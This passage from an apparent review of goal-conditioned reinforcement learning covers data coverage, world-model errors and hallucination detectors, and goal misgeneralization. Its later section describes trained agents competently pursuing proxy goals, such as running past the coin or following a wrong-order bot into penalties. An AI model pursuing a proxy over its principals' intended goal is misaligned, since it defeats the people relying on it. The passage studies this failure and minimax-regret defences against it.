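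Cloning sometimes improved with shorter recordings, rising from 29% to 45% in the medium maze and from 11% to 67% when the robot saw only images. This fits Zhou, Dong and Kao's finding that distant goals harm imitation, since short recordings contain only nearby goals. But HIQL's 94% on short recordings is hard to reconcile with its poor results in Sobal and colleagues' tests. The stitch recordings pass through every part of the maze, which explains why HIQL did better on them than in the missing-doorway test, but not why it did better than in the two-room test with short recordings.

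Park and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the amount of random noise in the actions of the scripted expert that made the recordings. On the simplest task, picking up a cube and placing it, removing the noise cut success from 99% to 6%. Without noise, the recordings contain only tidy movements, so an agent that drifts slightly off course has no example of how to recover. Park and colleagues suggest that coverage may deserve much higher priority than expert quality when collecting data. The explore recordings show that there can also be too much noise.

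Differences in coverage can make other comparisons on this benchmark hard to interpret. In *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agents that receive images learn to move cubes from noisy recordings, which cover more states, while the agents that receive coordinates learn from the standard recordings. A difference between their scores could come from the input or the coverage.

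### When one goal is enough

Some agents do well without training on a wide range of goals. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, trained a contrastive agent on four tasks: putting a lid on a box, moving a block between bins, inserting a peg and getting through a spiral maze. In one version, the agent pursued the same difficult goal in every episode. In the other, it pursued goals drawn evenly from a list of easy, medium and hard goals that people had written. Training on the single goal led to considerably higher success on all four tasks, over five runs each.

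A random policy never solved any of the three arm tasks in 600,000 episodes, but the single-goal agent first put the lid on the box after about 3,200 attempts and first inserted the peg after about 16,000. It learned to move its hand, then to push the object, and then to pick it up, without being given any easier goals.

However, the agent was tested on the same goal it had pursued throughout training, so the main result concerns exploration rather than new goals. Training also covered more goals than the title suggests. Although the agent pursued only one goal, its policy was also trained on other states as goals, and performance fell when Liu and colleagues removed that training.

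In one experiment, Liu and colleagues tested their agents in new conditions by moving the lid or the peg by up to 5 centimetres in each direction, either at the start of the episode or partway through. The single-goal agent did better than the one trained on a range of goals in three of the four tests. The researchers suggest that the single-goal agent had explored more and so had seen more unusual states. If that is right, the range of goals an agent is given in training is a poor measure of how much its training covers.

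The result depends on the learning algorithm. Other algorithms given the same single goal rarely reached it, except in the spiral maze. Contrastive learning also did poorly when one large network replaced its separate encodings of actions and goals. When given an impossible goal in a maze, the agent moved towards it until it got stuck, leaving many places unvisited.

Tests on a single goal can also give a misleading ranking. In one large maze, Park and colleagues found that GCIQL beat QRL by 64% to 37% when the test used one start-goal pair. With five pairs, QRL beat GCIQL by 75% to 34%, although the training recordings also differed.

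A larger network can help without any change to the list of goals. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) increased the depth of contrastive agents to as many as 1,024 layers, where most work in the field uses two to five. The agents explored from scratch, with no demonstrations or rewards. On simulated movement and manipulation tasks, performance rose by a factor of 2 to 50, and the deeper agents also learned different kinds of behaviour. These gains are for reaching commanded goals and do not measure how well an agent handles goals it never practised. However, they mean that a comparison of two goal samplers may give a different result with a deeper network.

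### Results by kind of goal

| Kind of test goal | Change in training | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the covered range | Park and colleagues removed the noise from recordings of cube placing | Fell from 99% to 6% |
| New pairing of start and goal | Sobal and colleagues removed every trip through the door, with the amount of data fixed | Goal-conditioned methods fell from 86–96% to 8–26%; PLDM from 80% to 34%; HILP stayed at 100% |
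| New pairing of start and goal | Park and colleagues used short recordings instead of long ones in the large maze | HIQL fell from 91% to 67%; contrastive RL from 83% to 11% |
| New pairing: object moved, same goal | Liu and colleagues used one hard command instead of a range | Better in three of four tests |
| New combination: maze walls | Sobal and colleagues trained on 5 to 40 layouts, with the amount of data fixed | PLDM generalised from five layouts; the other methods failed |
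| New combination: several objects in a goal image | No controlled test found | Unknown |
| Outside the covered range | Tangri and colleagues cut the commands to one quadrant | Fell with and without built-in symmetry; no success rates given |
| Outside the covered range | Yang and colleagues withheld the left half of the table, with no full-range comparison | GOAT scored 76% on the left and 96% on the right |
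| Infeasible | No controlled test found | Practice cannot make the goal reachable |

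## New combinations and model errors that wider practice leaves unsolved

No agent can practise every combination of the things that vary in a scene. Suppose five factors matter, such as the positions of the gripper, two pucks, a drawer and a lid, and each has ten distinguishable values. That makes 100,000 combinations, and at a minute each, a robot would need more than two months to practise them all once.

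The robot may not need them all. If each outcome depends on only two of the factors, it is enough to have met every pair of values. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, which makes 1,000 cells to cover. One arrangement of the whole scene fills ten cells at once, one for each pair of factors, so the robot needs at least 100 arrangements, or about 750 if it picks them at random. With $n$ factors of $v$ values each, and outcomes that depend on $k$ factors, the number of cells is

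$$\binom{n}{k}\, v^k$$

| Factors that each outcome depends on | Cells to cover | Arrangements needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Practice can therefore cover the relevant combinations when each outcome depends on few factors, but not when everything affects everything else. Even in the first case, the agent has to learn which factors it can ignore.

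### Covering pairs instead of whole tasks

In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this arithmetic on a simulated arm that had to put an object in a container and then press a button. Four objects, four containers and four buttons made 64 possible tasks. The researchers chose 16 tasks that included every pairing of object and container, object and button, and container and button exactly once. A policy trained on demonstrations of those 16 tasks succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48. A policy trained on all 64 tasks succeeded 78.6% of the time.

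A policy trained on four tasks that together included every object, container and button once succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts at the remaining tasks. After further training with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, its success rate rose to 54.7%. The tasks were no longer new, but a policy trained from scratch with the same total budget did much worse. The original policy had apparently learned to grasp, place and press, and mainly lacked the ability to connect unfamiliar instructions to those skills.

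The training loss did not indicate how well a policy would do on unseen tasks. It was almost the same for policies trained on 4, 8 and 16 tasks, while their success rates on unseen tasks were about 1%, 24% and 82%.

The pairs that an agent needs depend on the task. In another experiment, the arm had to put two objects in different containers, but the instruction named only the second container, so the right place for the first object depended on a later part of the instruction. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks at 12 but cut the number of different pairings of first object and second container from 12 to 4. Success on new tasks fell, and the arm more often put both objects in the same container. A policy that received only the current step of the instruction had done well when the steps were independent, but here that step didn't indicate which container to avoid for the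 first object.

*Learning by Analogy* (2025) proves a related result for models with layers of hidden variables. Such a model can handle a new combination if the inputs that each variable needs have appeared together in some training example. For instance, it can infer how a peacock eats rice if its training examples include a chicken eating rice. This condition is easier to meet when each variable has fewer inputs.

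### Familiar states and actions in new combinations

A world model can also face new combinations of states and actions. *AnyGoal*, by Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, tests whether world models can predict the results of familiar actions in familiar states when the two rarely occurred together in training. The researchers trained models on expert recordings of four simulated tasks and tested them on eight variants with the same physics.

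| Training task | New task | What the agent must do | Handles an object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms: go through a gap to a target | Route | Follow a triangular route | No |
| Push-T: push a T-shaped block onto a target | Avoid-T | Go to a corner without touching the block | No |
| Push-T | Stack-T | Lay the block across the target, turned the opposite way | Yes |
| Push-T | Anti-goal | Push the block off the target into a corner | Yes |
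| Insert-Peg: put a peg in a slot | Avoid-Peg | Move around the box without touching the peg | No |
| Insert-Peg | Extract-Peg | Pull the peg out and put it elsewhere | Yes |
| Cube: pick up a cube and place it | Cube-Hop | Move and turn the gripper, leaving the cube alone | No |
| Cube | Cube-Diagonal | Hold the cube by opposite edges instead of opposite faces | Yes |

To make sure that each factor was familiar, Nam and colleagues ran three checks on quantities such as the block's position, the block's angle and the action:

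- At least 99% of the new values had to lie between the smallest and largest training values.
- At least 95% had to be no further from the training average than 99% of the training data was, after allowing for correlations.
- At least 95% had to fall where the training data was at least as dense as it was around its own sparsest 1%.

All eight tasks passed the range check, which does not apply to angles that wrap around. A separate density test on the action, agent and objects together measured how much of each task lay where the training data was sparse.

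Each test goal was a state that occurred 25 steps after the starting state in a recording of the new task, so every goal was feasible. A filter that rejects infeasible targets would therefore not have helped.

Five of the models learned from camera images. LeWorldModel, Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM predict encodings of future views, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate the views themselves. Three other models received the true positions and angles instead, so the researchers could separate errors in interpreting images from errors in predicting movement. To choose actions, a planner tried 300 action sequences in each model, kept the 30 with the best predicted results, sampled new sequences around them, and repeated this 30 times.

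### How a world model can come to ignore actions

When the agent in Push-T is far from the block, the expert nearly always moves towards it. The recordings therefore show what happens when an expert is in control, which is an average over the expert's own choices:

$$T^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \int T(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,da$$

Here $T$ gives the true effects of actions and $\pi$ is the expert's policy. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, a model can predict the next state perfectly without using the action. But when a planner uses such a model to evaluate moving away from the block, the model still predicts that the agent will get closer. Every candidate action has the same predicted result, so the planner can't use the predictions to choose between them.

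*UWM-JEPA* (2026) describes this weakness in models that learn to predict encodings. The target is the encoding of a recorded view that already contains the action's effect, so the predictor can match it without using the action as an input.

Nam and colleagues looked for this problem by taking recorded states, replacing the action with alternatives from a fixed set of nine, and measuring how much LeWorldModel's internal representation of the result changed. In all four environments, the representation changed less in states where the expert's behaviour was more predictable. This is only a correlation, and they caution that a small change does not necessarily mean the prediction is wrong.

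LeWorldModel's planning success fell from 85% on Push-T to 27% on Avoid-T, DINO-WM's from 74% to 11%, and DriftWorld's from 43% to 0%. Avoid-T should be easy because the agent only has to move across open space. Sensorimotor World Model scored 85% on both tasks. It trains with an extra network that must recover the action from two successive encodings, which encourages the encoder to preserve whatever the action changed. Its result fits the explanation that the other models had learned to ignore actions.

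However, the three models given true positions reached 99–100% on Avoid-T after training on the same expert recordings, and one of them used LeWorldModel's predictor architecture. Narrow recordings therefore do not always produce a model that ignores actions, and learning from images must have contributed to the failures. The encoder may misread an image when the agent is in an unusual place relative to the block, even if it has seen each position separately.

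### Free movement and contact

The table shows planning success on all twelve tasks. The last column gives the range for the three models with true states.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | True states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two rooms** | 89% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 76% | 99–100% |
| Route | 81% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 62% | 100% |
| **Push-T** | 85% | 85% | 74% | 43% | 5% | 89–93% |
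| Avoid-T | 27% | 85% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |
| Stack-T | 46% | 32% | 41% | 19% | 4% | 54–71% |
| Anti-goal | 57% | 51% | 42% | 14% | 5% | 76–81% |
| **Insert-Peg** | 27% | 70% | 35% | 63% | 2% | 71–74% |
| Avoid-Peg | 28% | 74% | 37% | 69% | 35% | 81–92% |
| Extract-Peg | 6% | 24% | 11% | 19% | 9% | 17–25% |
| **Cube** | 31% | 73% | 60% | 31% | 11% | 21–30% |
| Cube-Hop | 7% | 75% | 89% | 49% | 6% | 58–95% |
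| Cube-Diagonal | 27% | 52% | 55% | 35% | 7% | 11–19% |

Planning with true states held up or improved on all four new tasks that involve only free movement, and got worse on all four that involve handling an object. Sensorimotor World Model showed nearly the same pattern, so training an encoder to preserve the effects of actions did not solve the problem with handling objects.

Free movement is easier to recombine than contact because an action has much the same effect everywhere. If a command moves the gripper two centimetres left in one part of the table, it probably does so in another. But when the gripper touches a block, the result depends on where it touches, from which direction, and how the block is turned. A model trained on examples of each of these separately may still fail to predict their combined effect.

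Nam and colleagues trained no models on recordings of the new tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of each drop comes from unfamiliar combinations and how much from the tasks being harder. Pulling out a peg and carrying it to a new place may be harder than inserting it, even for a model trained on plenty of relevant data. Results on the free-movement tasks may likewise look good partly because those tasks are easy.

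Prediction errors are more direct evidence about the models. With true states, errors on object-handling tasks were often 10 to 1,000 times those on the training task. Some of these ratios are large because the original errors were tiny. On Cube-Diagonal, two models' errors rose about 900-fold and 1,000-fold, while the error of the third, a small version of DriftWorld, fell by about 40%. But the third model's error had started roughly 1,000 times larger than the others'. If the errors are measured on the same scale, all three models ended up with similar errors, between 0.03 and 0.05.

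A model can also plan well despite large prediction errors. On Cube-Hop, the same two models' errors were 14 and 30 times as large as on the training task, but their success rates rose from 30% to 95% and from 21% to 58%. In open space, many paths lead to the goal, and the planner only has to find one of them.

The two-room environment has the opposite problem. Over 25 steps, every model predicted the triangular routes better than the original journeys, and DriftWorld's error fell by about 99%. But the success rates of LeWorldModel, DriftWorld and IRASim fell by 8 to 17 percentage points. Only the agent's position changes, and the models had seen all those positions, so unfamiliar images can't be the reason. Nam and colleagues suggest that the learned latent space distorts differences that matter for planning. This is plausible for LeWorldModel, since Singh found that latent distance can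 be misleading in a two-room environment. DriftWorld and IRASim instead choose plans by comparing pixels, which works badly when the agent is small in the image.

### When familiar parts are enough

Nam and colleagues give a condition under which a model can predict new combinations correctly without having seen them. They divide the physics into mechanisms, one for each factor that can change. A mechanism may work differently in different regimes, such as free movement, contact and grasping. In regime $r$, the next value of factor $k$ is

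$$z_{k,t+1} = T_{k,r}(u_{k,t})$$

where $u_{k,t}$ contains only the parts of the current state and action that affect that factor. The condition is that every mechanism receives only inputs that the training data covered:

$$\mathcal{U}^{\text{test}}_{k,r} \subseteq \mathcal{U}^{\text{train}}_{k,r} \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and } r$$

In the earlier example, an arm has moved a red puck and a blue puck to the left separately and must now put both there. As long as the pucks don't touch, the red puck's movement depends on where the gripper touches it and how the gripper moves, not on the blue puck's position. Practice with each puck separately can therefore cover everything the model needs. But if one puck has to knock the other out of the way, the outcome depends on a collision, and the model's training data may not include any.

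The proof also assumes that:

- the state contains everything needed to predict what happens next, and the physics stays the same when the goal changes;
- each mechanism depends on only a few inputs;
- training has found the correct mechanisms for the inputs it covered, and the model can tell which regime applies.

If $\epsilon_{k,r}$ is the largest error of a learned mechanism on the inputs it covered, the error in predicting the whole next state is at most

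$$\Big(\sum_k \epsilon_{k,r}^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

With five factors and an error of 0.01 in each, the bound is about 0.022. It applies to a single prediction, but the planner in these experiments chains five.

The result from Nam and colleagues depends on the assumption that training finds the correct mechanisms. If the red puck was always on the left when the drawer was open in the recordings, a model could fit them by making the puck's movement depend on the drawer. It would then fail when the drawer was closed, even though the training data covered every input that affects the puck. Nam and colleagues present their result as one sufficient condition and do not argue that expert recordings satisfy it. Their experiments do not test it either, because they compare single factors and complete combinations, not the inputs to each mechanism.

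### What this means for agents that set their own goals

All the models in *AnyGoal* learned from experts with one kind of goal per environment. An agent that practises many goals should produce better data for a world model, because its actions in a given state vary with the goal:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \int \pi(a \mid s,g)\,p_{\text{practice}}(g)\,dg$$

A robot arm that has practised reaching points all around the table will have left the same spot in many directions, so a model trained on that practice can't predict the arm's next position without using the action. Exploration like LEXA's should make the data more varied. Recombining old recordings, as TD-Aug does, cannot add the effect of an action that nobody recorded.

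Contact is harder to cover in this way because goals usually describe where things should end up. In Cube-Diagonal, the cube can end up in the same places as in the original task, and only the grip is different. An agent could practise every cube position with the standard grip and never learn what happens when it holds the cube by its edges. Practising a wide range of goals therefore does not guarantee that the agent experiences the full range of inputs to each mechanism. These are predictions from the theory, since Nam and colleagues did not test agents that set their own goals.

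### Finding and repairing the gaps

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, make the case for better coverage. By hallucination they mean a prediction that looks plausible but doesn't match what would really happen. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on simulated recordings of 200 tasks and found three kinds:

- The encoder misreads the scene. For example, the model reconstructs an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from its training data.
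- The model ignores the action.
- The imagined future becomes physically impossible. In the game Pong, for example, the ball jumps back into play after a point.

In the tasks they mapped, hallucinations clustered where the model had little data, especially at the edges of the area that the recordings covered.

They also developed three ways to detect hallucinations without knowing the true outcome. One decodes the predicted latent state $\hat z$ into an image, encodes the image again, and measures how much the state has changed:

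$$u_r = \lVert \hat z - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat z)) \rVert$$

The first method encodes and decodes a state, then measures how much it has changed. States unlike anything the encoder and decoder have learned tend to change more. The second measures how much a single prediction changes as the model refines it. The third repeats the prediction from different random starting points and compares the results. Hansen and Wang divide each measurement by the amount of movement in the scene, because scenes with more movement are harder to predict anyway.

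All three measurements correlated at about 0.80 with the actual prediction error on recordings held out from training. In separating cases where the model ignored the action from cases where it didn't, they scored 0.87–0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.92–0.94 at identifying predicted futures that diverged from reality, but the amount of movement alone scored 0.93, so the new measurements added little there.

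An agent can also use a detector to choose where to collect data. It imagines several courses of action, picks the one with the highest predicted hallucination, and carries it out in the real environment. Hansen and Wang tried this on ten tasks missing from the original training data. They collected 50 recordings per task in several ways, trained the model further on each collection, and measured how well it predicted and how useful it was for planning. In the table, prediction quality is relative to repeating the last image, and planning scores run from 0 to 1.

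| Added recordings | Prediction quality | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Agent takes no action | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Agent seeks out hallucinations | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Person playing freely | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

Seeking out hallucinations improved planning a little over half as much as expert recordings did, and it didn't require an expert. Random actions improved the predictions almost as much but made planning worse than it was with no new data. Hansen and Wang suggest that random actions don't cover enough of the environment, and that planning depends mainly on accuracy in the narrow range of situations that matter for the task.

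The planning scores are rough because each averages only three episodes per task. On ten tasks already in the training data, even recordings in which the agent did nothing raised the score from 0.256 to 0.316, compared with 0.332 for recordings that targeted hallucinations, so some of the improvement may come from more training. With all the recordings combined, the model reached only 0.390 on the new tasks. Those tasks were no longer new to the model by then, so the experiment measures how easily a gap in its training can be repaired, not how well it performs on tasks that are still new to it.

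Hansen and Wang describe hallucination as mainly a coverage problem, whereas Nam and colleagues argue that complete coverage is unrealistic and that models need more suitable structure. The two views are compatible if the important gaps are few and a detector can find them. When outcomes depend on many factors at once, as they often do in physical contact, the number of gaps grows too quickly for data collection alone to fill them.

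Besides collecting data, *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) considers giving more weight to rare actions in training and using more computation when planning. An action's weight is how often it should occur in a scene divided by how often it does in the data. As with Skew-Fit, this can't help with an action that never occurs in the data. During planning, averaging more imagined futures for each candidate action reduces random error but not bias. If a model always predicts that the gripper will approach the block, even when it won't, averaging a thousand imagined futures won't correct the mistake.

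### Which new data helps

Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, measure how much a set of recordings can teach a model about actions. They use the mutual information between the action $A$ and the next state $S'$, once the current state $S$ is known:

$$I(A; S' \mid S)$$

Over a given mixture of states and actions, there is a proven limit to how much knowing the action can improve a model's predictions. If an expert always moves towards the block from a given spot, the limit there is zero. If the recordings contain four equally common actions with clearly different results, it is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats. A larger network can't raise the limit. A model may still extrapolate correctly to actions outside the mixture, as the models with true states apparently did in Avoid-T.

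Their method, AIM, rewards an agent for actions whose effects are easy to tell apart but uncommon in the existing data, and for visiting rarely seen states. In Push-T, they started with about 3,000 expert recordings and added 500 made in different ways. They then had the model predict 33 steps of a weak policy's behaviour from images. They calculated the share of pixels it placed correctly for the gripper and for the block, and used the lower figure as the score.

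| Training recordings | Pixels placed correctly |
|---|---|
| 3,000 expert | 20% |
| 300,000 expert | 22% |
| 3,000 expert + 500 recoveries from mistakes | 22% |
| 3,000 expert + 500 seeking prediction errors | 19% |
| 3,000 expert + 500 from DIAYN | 19% |
| 3,000 expert + 500 from AIM | 34% |

Neither a hundred times as many expert recordings nor two established ways of exploring without a task helped much. Bateman and colleagues think broad exploration can create "islands" of data, far from the expert's behaviour, that are hard for the model to connect with what it has already learned. AIM starts with variations on the expert's behaviour and spreads outward. The other exploration methods did better with more data and on some other measures, so the result applies mainly when there is little new experience.

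AIM's advantage was much smaller for behaviour far from the expert's. When the test policy pushed the block away from its usual target, adding AIM's recordings raised the score from 15% to 17%, while using 300,000 expert recordings gave 20%. The ranking was different in a simpler environment with four rooms, where random actions worked best if episodes could start anywhere, but much less well if they always started in the same place. For an agent that sets its own goals, the best way to gather data may therefore depend on how much data it already has and how far the new goals are from that data.

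## Agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

In most of the failures described so far, the agent lacked some ability. The puck stopped short, or a bad prediction sent the gripper the wrong way. An agent can also fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. For example, if someone asks the arm to move the puck to the left corner, it might smoothly move its empty gripper there instead.

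In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that gives a reward only for touching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Go right" had become a proxy goal, which is a reward function that favours nearly the same behaviour as the true one in most training situations but very different behaviour in some new ones.

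Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add to the definition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, for example because it could do the task well after a little extra training. They show one agent failing first through lack of ability and then by competently pursuing the wrong goal. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. This was worse than standing still, which would have scored about zero.

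Improving an agent's skills can therefore make its behavior worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a world model and a biased estimate of reward. A more accurate world model would reduce the agent's clumsy failures, but would also help it plan how to reach the wrong goal.

### Two readings of one photograph

Practising on many goals may not prevent this. Suppose, for example, that the arm pushes a puck along a ruler. The gripper starts at 10 centimetres, with the puck touching its right side at 13. Every goal photograph shows the end of a push, so the puck is always 3 centimetres to the right of the gripper. The reward is 0 if the puck ends within 2 centimetres of its place in the photograph, and −1 otherwise.

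One policy moves the gripper to where the photograph shows the gripper. Another moves the puck to where the photograph shows the puck.

| Goal photograph | Puck ends, "gripper there" | Reward | Puck ends, "puck there" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper at 20, puck at 23 | 23 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Gripper at 40, puck at 43 | 43 | 0 | 43 | 0 |
| Gripper at 70, puck at 73 | 73 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Added: gripper at 20, puck at 43 | 23 | −1 | 43 | 0 |

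Even if the arm practised ten thousand goals like the first three, spread evenly along the ruler, the two policies would earn the same reward on all of them. The added photograph distinguishes the policies because, to match it, the arm has to push the puck to 43 and then back away. The photograph combines two familiar positions in a new pairing, so a measure of goal coverage based only on the puck's position would not show that anything was missing.

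*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose two objectives have the same best policies in every training situation, and training may produce any capable agent that does well on the intended objective. Then training may produce an agent that pursues the other objective wherever the two differ.

The agent then learns whichever reading its network and learning algorithm pick up most easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in training had favoured colour over shape.

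The added photograph helps only if the reward depends on the puck. With a reward like LEXA's cosine distance, an agent can earn most of the reward by matching the arm's posture, so the reward itself favours the wrong reading of the goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this problem goal misspecification and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralization, in which the agent draws the wrong lesson from its training.

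An agent that sets its own goals may accidentally photograph the puck and gripper apart if its arm backs away after a push. Density weighting would then make that rare view a more frequent goal.

### When separating situations are rare

Training often includes a few situations that separate the true goal from the proxy. Shah and colleagues built a game in which the agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. In 25-step episodes, monsters are almost always present, so collecting shields is nearly always sensible. Agents trained on these short episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step tests after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which include periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

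In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Varying the placement helped less in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained agents to find cheese placed at random within a region in the top right corner, and varied the size of the region. Agents still used the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often elsewhere in the region.

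In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why rare training cases that separate the true goal from a proxy goal may not be enough to teach an agent the true goal. A level $\theta$ is one configuration of the environment, such as a maze with its walls and cheese. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the levels the agent meets afterwards. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1.

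Ordinary training maximises average return. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, one training level in a thousand is distinguishing, and a policy that follows the proxy scores nothing there. That policy loses only 0.001 on average. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop at this policy. The paper's first theorem shows more generally that whenever $\alpha$ is no larger than the tolerance $\varepsilon$, some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best training average pursues the proxy perfectly after training and falls more than $\beta C$ short on the true goal. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy.

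The alternative uses regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the distribution of levels $\Lambda$ to make it as large as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\Lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big]$$

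If the best possible return on the distinguishing levels is 0.9, the proxy-following policy still has an average regret of less than 0.001, but its worst-case regret is 0.9. The adversary would give it only distinguishing levels. The second theorem states that if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on every mixture of levels. This follows because regret on any mixture cannot exceed the worst-case regret, and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. The minimum is zero because a policy that sees the whole level could in principle act perfectly in each one.

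Regret also serves as a feasibility and difficulty filter, because it is zero both on impossible levels, where no agent could do better, and on levels the agent has mastered. An adversary that instead minimises the agent's return is rewarded for choosing impossible levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, in most runs about 80% of the levels the adversary kept had unreachable cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

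The guarantee rests on several idealizations:

- Training can include the distinguishing levels, and the reward is correct there.
- The adversary always finds the worst mixture. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how far it falls short.
- The agent sees everything about the level. If two levels look identical but need different actions, no policy can be best in both, and the unavoidable regret on some levels can hide avoidable regret on others.

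### Minimax-regret training in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small maze games. The cheese is usually in the top left corner in the first game and on a dish in the second. In the third, the agent needs keys to open chests, and keys are usually scarce, so hoarding them is a reasonable proxy. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

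Ordinary training, which drew levels at random from the mixture, produced agents that followed the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mixture in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. These agents did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy when the researchers measured it, so they had not simply failed to learn.

The regret-based methods keep a list of levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train the agent on those. One only replays levels it has already drawn, while another, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of them. In the corner game, all of them avoided the problem when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels. ACCEL remained robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, but only when the researchers calculated the best possible return for each level exactly.

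Longer ordinary training was a weak substitute for the regret-based methods. In the dish game, with one distinguishing level in a thousand, agents gradually stopped following the proxy after 200 million steps. With fewer such levels, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training helped less than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods. The comparison somewhat favours the regret-based methods, which gather extra episodes to estimate regret and took about twice as long per run for the same number of training steps.

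Without the exact calculation, an agent has to estimate the best possible return, here from its highest score so far on the level. If it has never done well there, the estimate is too low and its regret looks small. In the key game, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling. In mazes that differed only in where the cheese was, some trained agents also reached it in most places but missed it in a few.

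In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) confirm that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels. They propose a new regret estimate and a denser reward for the network that generates levels. Together, these consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments.

The adversary also needs access to distinguishing levels. ACCEL's normal edits moved walls and starting positions but not the cheese, so when the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL had no way to get any. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the edits move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented the failure even without distinguishing levels in the mixture.

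### What earlier goals leave behind

Minimax regret is a way to prevent an agent from pursuing the wrong goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, instead asked whether they could predict what an agent will pursue from its training history. Their agents moved through mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object, and 96 trained on one object and then another. They then tested all 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first.

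Training had never required a choice between two objects, so the choices could have been erratic. They were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 90% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties.

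Shape usually carried over more strongly than colour. Of all the features, the cross carried over most strongly and black, the colour of the maze walls, least. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted, so an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds.

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young treat an object's value as the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and assume that training raises those values until the current goal is worth a fixed amount. Suppose that amount is 1.4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives 0.7 to red and 0.7 to cross. If the next goal is a red ring, red already supplies half the value, so training adds only 0.35 to red and 0.35 to ring. The agent ends up valuing crosses twice as much as rings, although its latest goal was a red ring. In the real agents,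 too, a feature that appeared in both goals became stronger, and the new feature paired with it stayed weak.

The full model also allows features to differ in strength and to affect one another. It used 57 fitted parameters and predicted preferences well for 298 agents, including 190 that had trained with other objects or with distracting ones in view. The table compares it with versions that used less of the training history. One column also counts episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

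| Information used | Correct, counting "neither" | Correct, two objects only |
|---|---|---|
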